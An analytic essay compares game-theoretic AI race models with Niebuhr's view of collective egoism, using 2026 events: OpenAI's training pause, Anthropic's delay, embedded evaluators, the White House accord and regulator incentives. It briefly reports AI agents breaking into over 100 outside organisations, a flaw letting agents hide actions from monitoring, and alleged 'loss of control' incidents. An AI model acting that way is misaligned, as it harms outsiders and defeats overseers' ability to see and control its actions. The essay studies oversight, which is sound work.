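In a simple Prisoner's Dilemma, a company would not stop while its rivals kept going. But in that game a disaster harms both sides equally, whereas these break-ins were mainly a problem for OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Any of them might sue, complain to a regulator or take its business elsewhere.

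Liability alone could lead a company to pause, as an invented example shows. Suppose pausing costs the company 10, and continuing carries a 20 per cent chance of a break-in that does 90 of damage. If the company expects to pay for all the damage, continuing costs it 18 on average, so it pauses. If it expects to pay for only a third, continuing costs it 6 on average, so it continues. The company's concern for other people and its rival's behavior are the same in both cases.

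Niebuhr's account also fits, because he expected groups to change when some power backed the criticism. Warnings about AI safety had circulated for a decade, as Axios noted, but OpenAI stopped training after its agents had harmed outsiders who had the power to respond. Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". A game theorist could reply that the company had learned something new and raised its estimate of the risk. But Altman had been warning about AI for years, so his remark suggests that the danger had not seemed quite real to him before, which is closer to Bénabou's description of denial. One remark to reporters is not enough to decide between these explanations.

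In its newsletter the week of the August announcement, OpenAI wrote of the pause that "the point is not to stop progress". In the next item, it described its business as a "flywheel", in which more users bring more revenue, which pays for more computing power and more capable models. A company could consistently believe both that it should train more carefully and that it should grow as quickly as it safely can. But its commercial interest gives it a reason to decide early that training is safe again.

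OpenAI decided for itself when to resume. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during an earlier review. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. Outsiders therefore could not easily tell whether OpenAI ended the pause because it was safe to resume or because it was impatient, though this doesn't show that it resumed too early.

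### Amodei's proposal and the replies

In September Amodei proposed that developers slow down. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on standards and limits, and governments would seek a global agreement. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its rivals did. The second would need the rivals' cooperation, and some help from government because the law makes certain kinds of coordination between competitors difficult.

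Outlook India reported that Altman agreed the industry needed to pace itself and said OpenAI would take evaluators too, and that Musk replied, "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Only Altman made a new commitment, and taking evaluators was the one thing Anthropic had offered to do alone.

This exchange fits a Stag Hunt fairly well. In that game, a company pauses once it is confident enough that its rival will too, so evaluators who raised its confidence could start a joint pause without changing anyone's payoffs. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, the extra confidence would not lead a company to pause. It might still invite evaluators to please its customers, or because it hoped for a law that would bind everyone, but their presence alone would not slow the race.

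The companies have partly kept the promise. METR agreed in October to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices, and in November it reported that AI assistance was nearly doubling the models' rate of improvement. But the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that neither company has given evaluators everything an employee could see, because each has trade secrets to protect and the arrangement is expensive and inconvenient. A game theorist would expect this, because the access that would best reassure a rival is also the most likely to reveal something useful to it.

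Amodei's description of his own company resembles what Niebuhr called pride of virtue. In September he wrote that Anthropic had tried to put "caution over speed and prudence over profit". In November he wrote that its record "validates the overall strategy", though he admitted many mistakes. People with this kind of pride usually resent inspection, but Amodei asked for it and wrote that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves completely. Niebuhr wanted outside power to check self-righteous groups, so a group that invites such a check is hard to explain with the crudest version of his theory.

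Amodei's proposed rules would be less of a difficulty for Niebuhr's account of group selfishness if they mainly hurt Anthropic's competitors. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites critics who warn that government intervention could protect the profits of established firms. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, similarly complained about Amodei's second essay that the leading laboratories would write the rules and shut others out. The rules could have this effect even if Amodei proposed them only for safety. One test of his motives would be whether he also supported a rule that hurt Anthropic more than its rivals.

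Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to hold China back and preserve American dominance. The Chinese reaction looks like an example of the distrust that groups in the experiments had for each other's messages. The distrust was not unreasonable, though, since Amodei wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on exports to China.

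### A delay without an incident

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay would give the company time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief could use to run the model. He added that no security incident or credible sign of one had prompted the delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that the company had also moved staff to security work, found and fixed more than 18,000 problems, and paused the general release of new frontier models.

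*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the lead is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. No rival had promised to wait as well. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a polemical web post and not a strong source, Google released four new Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November. Those releases came before Amodei's announcement, so they don't show how Google responded to it, but they give no sign of a joint slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI each chose how long to pause, and neither made its pause conditional on the other's.

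A delay that sets a developer back in this way counts against the claims that competition always forces developers to race and that groups never give up an advantage for the sake of others. More careful versions of both accounts can allow for it. In Roussel and colleagues' Subversion world, the leader pauses even though its rival races. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader may wait for safety to improve, and a firm can gain from pausing alone because its rival also wants to avoid a disaster. Niebuhr allowed that individuals could sometimes restrain themselves and that groups found it harder, so one exception does not refute him.

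If a leader let a rival catch up for the sake of safety, that would favour the incentive account over Niebuhr's. The delay comes close to this case, but Anthropic gave up time without necessarily giving up its lead. Part of the work also served the company directly, since stolen weights would let a competitor use a model that Anthropic had paid to train. The delay would have been stronger evidence of restraint if it had been spent entirely on alignment work that benefited everyone.

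Amodei also promised that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. A company with a three-month lead could lose all of it by waiting 90 days alone, but at most about a sixth of it by waiting 14. A company willing to accept a long wait only if its rivals did the same would promise a short one and ask for a law requiring more. A follower of Niebuhr might answer that a 14-day wait lets the company feel virtuous while sacrificing very little.

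The 14-day wait for each model probably delays Anthropic's research by less than 14 days, because its staff and older models can continue the same work. The mathematician Olle Häggström calls the offer inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes for the sake of argument that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach dangerous levels. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while the waits that Amodei wants the law to require would total 360 to 540 days.

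### Shares, reputation and government pressure

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, 11 days before the essay, so some people suspected that the call for restraint was marketing. Tech Trenches found that Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in its prospectus, filed on 26 October, as one of the risks of buying its shares. Even this sceptical author believes that the company delayed something, because a false statement in the prospectus could lead to legal trouble. But nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and the company released new versions of two of its models ten days before the shares went on sale.

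The company also gave slightly different reasons. It told investors that the delay was meant to protect its weights from theft. In the essay, Amodei added the aim of better alignment, which sounds less self-interested. The company may have widened its plans in the meantime, or the prospectus may have left alignment out for brevity. Evidence that alignment became a reason only after the decision would support Niebuhr's view that groups find moral reasons for what they already want to do.

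Anthropic's share price rose by 7 or 8 per cent on the morning of the essay, but the rise is almost no evidence of how much the company sacrificed by delaying. If investors had rewarded the delay, Anthropic would have had a selfish reason for it and would have sacrificed little. But some funds had to buy the shares because a major index was adding the company at the end of that day, and investors could have read about the delay a month earlier.

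A reputation for caution helps Anthropic recruit staff and win customers, so a game theorist can include it in the payoff. Niebuhr would call the wish for that reputation a form of pride if the company valued it for more than the staff and customers it brings. Both would predict that Anthropic delays a model when enough people will hear about the delay. Reputation would be a weaker explanation for a delay that the company kept secret and outsiders discovered only years later.

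Government pressure is another possible explanation, though it may not always push towards caution. Enterprise AI World's headline connects the February policy with threats from the US Department of Defense, though Anthropic itself blamed competition. The Council on Foreign Relations reported in June that the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its two newest models. By November, according to Lotz, demands for new restrictions on AI were growing in Washington. A company might slow down to avoid a stricter law or to influence what the law would require. But Google faced the same Congress and apparently kept releasing models, so this pressure does not by itself explain why Anthropic delayed a model.

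January offers a better test than any of these events. Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if its safety and security work isn't ready. An incentive model predicts that the company will be less willing to do so if waiting would let a rival overtake it. Niebuhr's account predicts that, in the same situation, the company will sincerely come to think the work is good enough. Evaluators inside Anthropic could distinguish the two explanations by recording beforehand what the company counts as ready. They could then check whether it met that standard, knowingly went ahead without meeting it, or convinced itself that a lower standard had been enough all along.

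## Where the two accounts recommend different remedies

Both accounts give reasons to put evaluators inside AI companies. A game theorist would want them because rivals could believe their reports, and Niebuhr because he did not trust any group to judge itself. The accounts agree less about merging developers, publishing what their systems can do, and improving relations between the companies.

### What each account would change

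Game theorists look for parts of the game that someone could change. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards methods that offer little reward for taking risks. They also suggest that developers build trust, share discoveries, agree on common aims or merge, all of which could reduce enmity. Later modellers add ways for developers to check on each other, and rules that bind all of them. Most of these changes would work without a change in anyone's character.

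Niebuhr gave his fullest defence of democracy in *The Children of Light and the Children of Darkness* (1944). The children of darkness, such as the Nazis, recognise no law above their own interest. The children of light, among whom he counted both free-market liberals and Marxists, believe that self-interest should answer to a higher law. Niebuhr called them foolish because they underestimate how strong self-interest is, in themselves as well as in others. He wanted them to understand it as well as their enemies did, so that they could "beguile, deflect, harness and restrain" it for the community's sake.

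Niebuhr thought people were capable of enough justice for democracy to work, but so inclined to injustice that they needed it. Anyone with power tends to confuse a private interest with the public good, so he wanted all power to face someone able to resist it. He made no exception for experts or churches, because he thought no group could judge impartially when it had a stake in the result.

Niebuhr also valued contrition. In *The Irony of American History* (1952), he wrote that a nation whose pretensions have led it into trouble can either give them up, which he called contrition, or cling to them more desperately. A contrite group still has interests, but it is less likely to treat every limit on those interests as an injustice.

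Niebuhr would probably have counted an AI company that wants to lead for humanity's sake among the children of light. He would have let it keep that purpose but wanted someone outside the company to have the power to stop it.

### Fewer developers or more rival powers

Armstrong and colleagues argue that the best way to reduce the number of competitors is to encourage them to merge. In their model, a team takes full precautions when it has no rivals to overtake. The formulas in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* imply that merging Gan's three laboratories into one would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 per cent, as a common rule would.

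Niebuhr had already criticised a similar remedy in *The Children of Light*, where he argued that Marxists were wrong to expect economic power to disappear once the state owned all property. The same few people would then hold both economic and political power. A single AI developer would raise the same problem, especially if a government ran it. Its AI might do exactly what its owners wanted and still leave everyone else worse off, and that outcome would count as a success in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

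Whether disaster or abuse of power is the greater danger depends partly on how risky the race is. Suppose a merger would remove all risk of disaster, but a developer without rivals has a 10 per cent chance of abusing its power in a way half as bad as a disaster. The expected harm from abuse then equals that of a 5 per cent chance of disaster. People outside the merged company should therefore prefer the merger if the race carries a 50 per cent risk of disaster, and continued rivalry if the risk is 2 per cent. These figures are invented, and no source in either literature estimates the chance of abuse.

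A merger within one country may not make the race safer. Suppose two American companies and a Chinese one compete, with µ = 1, an enmity of 0.5 and no information about capabilities. In the 2013 model, the probability of disaster is 33 per cent. If the American companies merge and nothing else changes, the probability falls to zero. But if the merger creates a national project and enmity on both sides rises to 0.75, it is 33 per cent again. Niebuhr's account of patriotism gives a reason to expect such a rise, since employees who once worked for a company would now work for their country.

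A shared rule on speed could slow the companies down while leaving them separate. But Gan's version maximises the companies' joint profits, and he leaves out the losses that a catastrophe would cause everyone else. Companies that wrote such a rule themselves might also use it to keep prices high. Gan would distinguish agreements about safety and the pace of research from agreements about prices or output, though he doesn't claim that exempting the first kind from competition law would be harmless. Niebuhr's distrust of judges who have a stake in the outcome suggests that someone other than the companies should write the rule.

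Armstrong and colleagues consider dividing teams, because extra competitors can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability. They think this would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams could not remember each other's capabilities. Niebuhr's rival powers could hardly meet that condition, because they have to watch each other to restrain each other.

### What openness reveals

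Watching a rival can make a race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, but can help to stop one in Fudenberg and Koh's. The difference comes mainly from when developers choose and what they learn. In the 2013 model, teams choose their precautions once, after learning how capable their rivals are. A team that finds its rival close behind therefore has to cut safety, and cannot offer to be careful if its rival does the same.

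In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms learn how fast their rivals have been developing and can then change speed. A firm that paces therefore knows that if it cheats, its rival will find out and may start to race. Secrecy weakens this threat. In the invented example discussed earlier, the safety threshold rises at half of full speed, and each year of a rival's full-speed progress costs a firm 10 per cent of its profits. If new models stay secret for two years, a firm that races gains a lead worth a year of full-speed work before its rival reacts. Its profits will then be about 10 per cent higher than if both had started racing together. If new models stay secret for only three months, the advantage is about 1 per cent.

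Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator working inside each firm could shorten or remove the delay. But they also find that joint racing remains an equilibrium however long the delay is, so an evaluator can make pacing possible between firms that want it without ensuring that they choose it.

Armstrong and colleagues would encourage teams to share information when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it private otherwise. They acknowledge that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach. As a compromise, which neither paper proposes, an evaluator could report whether a developer had kept to an agreed limit without publishing how close it was to its rivals. That might reassure rivals without showing them how little safety they would have to give up to win.

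In the 2013 model, two teams that had exactly equal capabilities and knew it would take no precautions, because the smallest cut in precautions would decide the race. Yet Gan finds that if every laboratory immediately published its capability research, all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. A team in the 2013 model keeps the advantage it gains by hurrying, whereas in Gan's model publication immediately passes that advantage to everyone. Nobody can then win by hurrying, and each laboratory also takes into account all the danger that its work adds. Gan admits that real publication would fall short of this, because laboratories would delay it or keep some work private, and foreign rivals would read what they published.

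None of these models explains why a developer's report should be accurate. An evaluator can catch a lie by checking it against the company's records. Self-deception is harder to catch, because a company might record a test honestly after persuading itself that a more worrying test was unnecessary. Niebuhr's suspicion of self-reporting therefore adds to the case for openness. The evaluator needs to choose some of the questions and hear from employees who disagree with their leaders.

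### How much goodwill can do

Armstrong and colleagues write that "friendly teams make friendly AIs", because teams with less enmity take fewer risks. Niebuhr would not have denied that friendship between scientists could help, but he doubted whether it would survive as company policy.

In the earlier calculation of enmity, two companies that each got 1 from their own success and 0.2 from their rival's faced a 37.5 per cent risk of disaster when neither cared about the other's result. Suppose better relations lead the companies' researchers to give the other side's result 0.4 of the weight of their own. If the companies act on that weight, both take full precautions. If collective egoism halves that weight to 0.2, the risk is still 19 per cent. Goodwill would then have removed about half the risk, which is useful but not enough to rely on.

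Changing the companies' incentives, for example through an agreement to share the prize, can work without any goodwill. Niebuhr would have asked who could make the winner share it. A company with the world's most powerful AI might be able to defy any court that ordered it to keep the agreement.

Contrition could instead change a company's opinion of itself. In Tan's model, a company that thinks itself safer than its rival has an extra reason to go first. That reason disappears if it comes to think they are equally safe, even though it fears disaster as much as before. A game theorist would hope to change the company's mind with evidence. Niebuhr thought that self-righteous people resist such evidence, so they may have to admit that they are capable of their rivals' faults before they can weigh it fairly.

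Contrition is also hard to rely on as a policy, because a company can express regret to help its reputation, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is sincere. They can learn more from whether it accepts limits that hurt its business than from how it describes its mistakes. A contrite company also still has to decide what to do about a rival that isn't.

### The White House accord

Both accounts expect an unenforced promise to be weak when breaking it brings a large advantage. A promise to cooperate fails in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, as does a voluntary pledge to slow down in Gan's model. The accounts differ more when the danger is great enough to make restraint an equilibrium. A game theorist can then expect self-interested companies to keep an unenforced promise as long as they trust each other, while Niebuhr would be slower to rely on that trust.

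On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Super intelligence* is the Trump administration's new name for AI in general. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers. Each company is to have:

- internal controls that monitor its models in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats, and stop them from breaking into other systems;
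- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the companies as writing that they were "committed to doing this" whether or not the law required it, and that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later. But the accord has no penalties, no common auditor and no single method of testing, and it does not require the companies to publish what the auditors find.

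The AI Responsibility Accord, a voluntary agreement on AI standards, gives no company authority over another. Each company finds its own auditor and answers to its own board, and the companies meet only to agree on standards and good practice. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, quote Trump telling reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", which would have been close to Niebuhr's remedy of setting power against power. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that Trump also called the arrangement "self-policing", which describes the accord's text better.

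A company that chooses and pays its auditor has some reason to choose a lenient one. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece about the accord, Desai (2026) asks who audits the auditors. The question is good, but Desai runs a firm that sells this kind of assurance and would benefit from stricter standards. Niebuhr would have noticed this self-interest without dismissing her argument.

Gan applies his model to the accord and concludes that it will not slow the race, because each laboratory still decides how much computing power to spend on making AI more capable and gains as much as before from hurrying. Audits could make the laboratories spend more on safety. If every laboratory raised its safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. But the laboratories would respond to the lower danger by raising capability research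 from 50 to 75 per cent of their computing power. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 4 per cent. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, and Gan does not measure how well the accord's monitoring or oversight would work.

The promise may also gain some force without a new law. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that voluntary commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that never signed. If a court compared a careless developer's conduct with the accord, breaking the promise could become expensive.

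### What happened after the signing

On 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that its officials later met the companies that had signed the accord and set a deadline for an external auditor. A deadline gives the government something definite to check, but it does not itself impose a penalty for missing it.

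OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company said this supported its commitments under the accord. METR, for example, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The assessors can use some of the same internal material as OpenAI's researchers, including source code and training data.

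This is less than Altman promised in September, when he said evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

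*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms under which Apollo can publish its findings. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. These terms protect trade secrets, but they also let OpenAI's leaders influence how much outsiders hear from the company's critics, and Niebuhr thought a group needed its critics in order to examine itself.

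thezvi thinks that the arrangement plausibly meets the accord but falls short of Altman's promise, and notes that OpenAI mentioned only the accord. A weak joint promise may have made it easier to retreat from a stronger individual one. Once the accord had set a common minimum, a company that went further would be revealing secrets that its rivals could keep. This is an inference, and the first round of assessments may yet lead to wider access.

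The government also changed its approach. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic report based on one by Bloomberg, says the task force warned developers in October to report and fix security incidents or face unspecified consequences. In November, its officials recommended that agencies limit companies' liability for such incidents for 12 months to encourage more reporting.

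Reducing liability for reported incidents could both help and harm, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company that keeps training has a 20 per cent chance of an incident, full liability would cost it 90, and outsiders discover half of the incidents it hides. The company hides incidents, because hiding one costs 45 on average and reporting one costs 90. Continuing to train therefore costs it 9 on average, so it pauses if a pause costs 8. If reporting costs only 30, the company reports its incidents and the government learns more about them. But continuing to train now costs the company only 6 on average, so it no longer pauses, and more incidents occur.

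### Who checks the regulator

Many of the remedies above need a government to write or enforce a rule. But a government is also a group, and Niebuhr thought nations were among the most selfish groups. The Super Intelligence Force's purpose, as quoted by Crowell & Moring, is to ensure that "America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". The Force is therefore helping America compete in the race while also helping to supervise the companies in it.

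The Justice Department's task force has similarly mixed duties. It coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, and it also advises on proposals to promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. At its request, prosecutors are supposed to notify it when they seek to open an investigation involving AI and before they seek charges. This could prevent duplicated work. Officials who want American companies to win could also use these notices to discourage a case against one of them, though there is no evidence that they have done so.

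An incentive model can represent this problem by giving the regulator its own payoffs. If disaster counts as a loss of 90, as in the earlier examples, a government that valued national victory at 10 would build against a paused rival only if the risk were below 10 per cent. A government that valued victory at 30 would build at any risk below 25 per cent. At a risk of 20 per cent, it might refuse to enforce a pause even if its own companies asked for one. Replacing corrupt officials with honest ones would not help if the honest ones wanted victory just as much.

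Niebuhr thought a community needed a central authority, because a balance of power with nothing above it could collapse into conflict. But that authority could become a tyranny, so he wanted the system of government to include ways to resist it, through courts, elections and rival parties. California provided one such check in November, when it sued OpenAI. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". California has its own interests, since an attorney general may want votes and the state benefits from having AI companies. But these differ from the federal government's interests, so the two are less likely to overlook the same fault.

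Adding checkers helps most when they can investigate separately. If three regulators each miss a serious fault 30 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it less than 3 per cent of the time. If they all rely on documents that the company selected, they may well all miss it. Adding checkers also blocks more safe models. If three regulators each wrongly object to a safe model 10 per cent of the time, again independently, at least one will object in 27 per cent of cases. A company could reasonably complain about the resulting delays, and a government that feared falling behind China would have a reason to take the complaint seriously.
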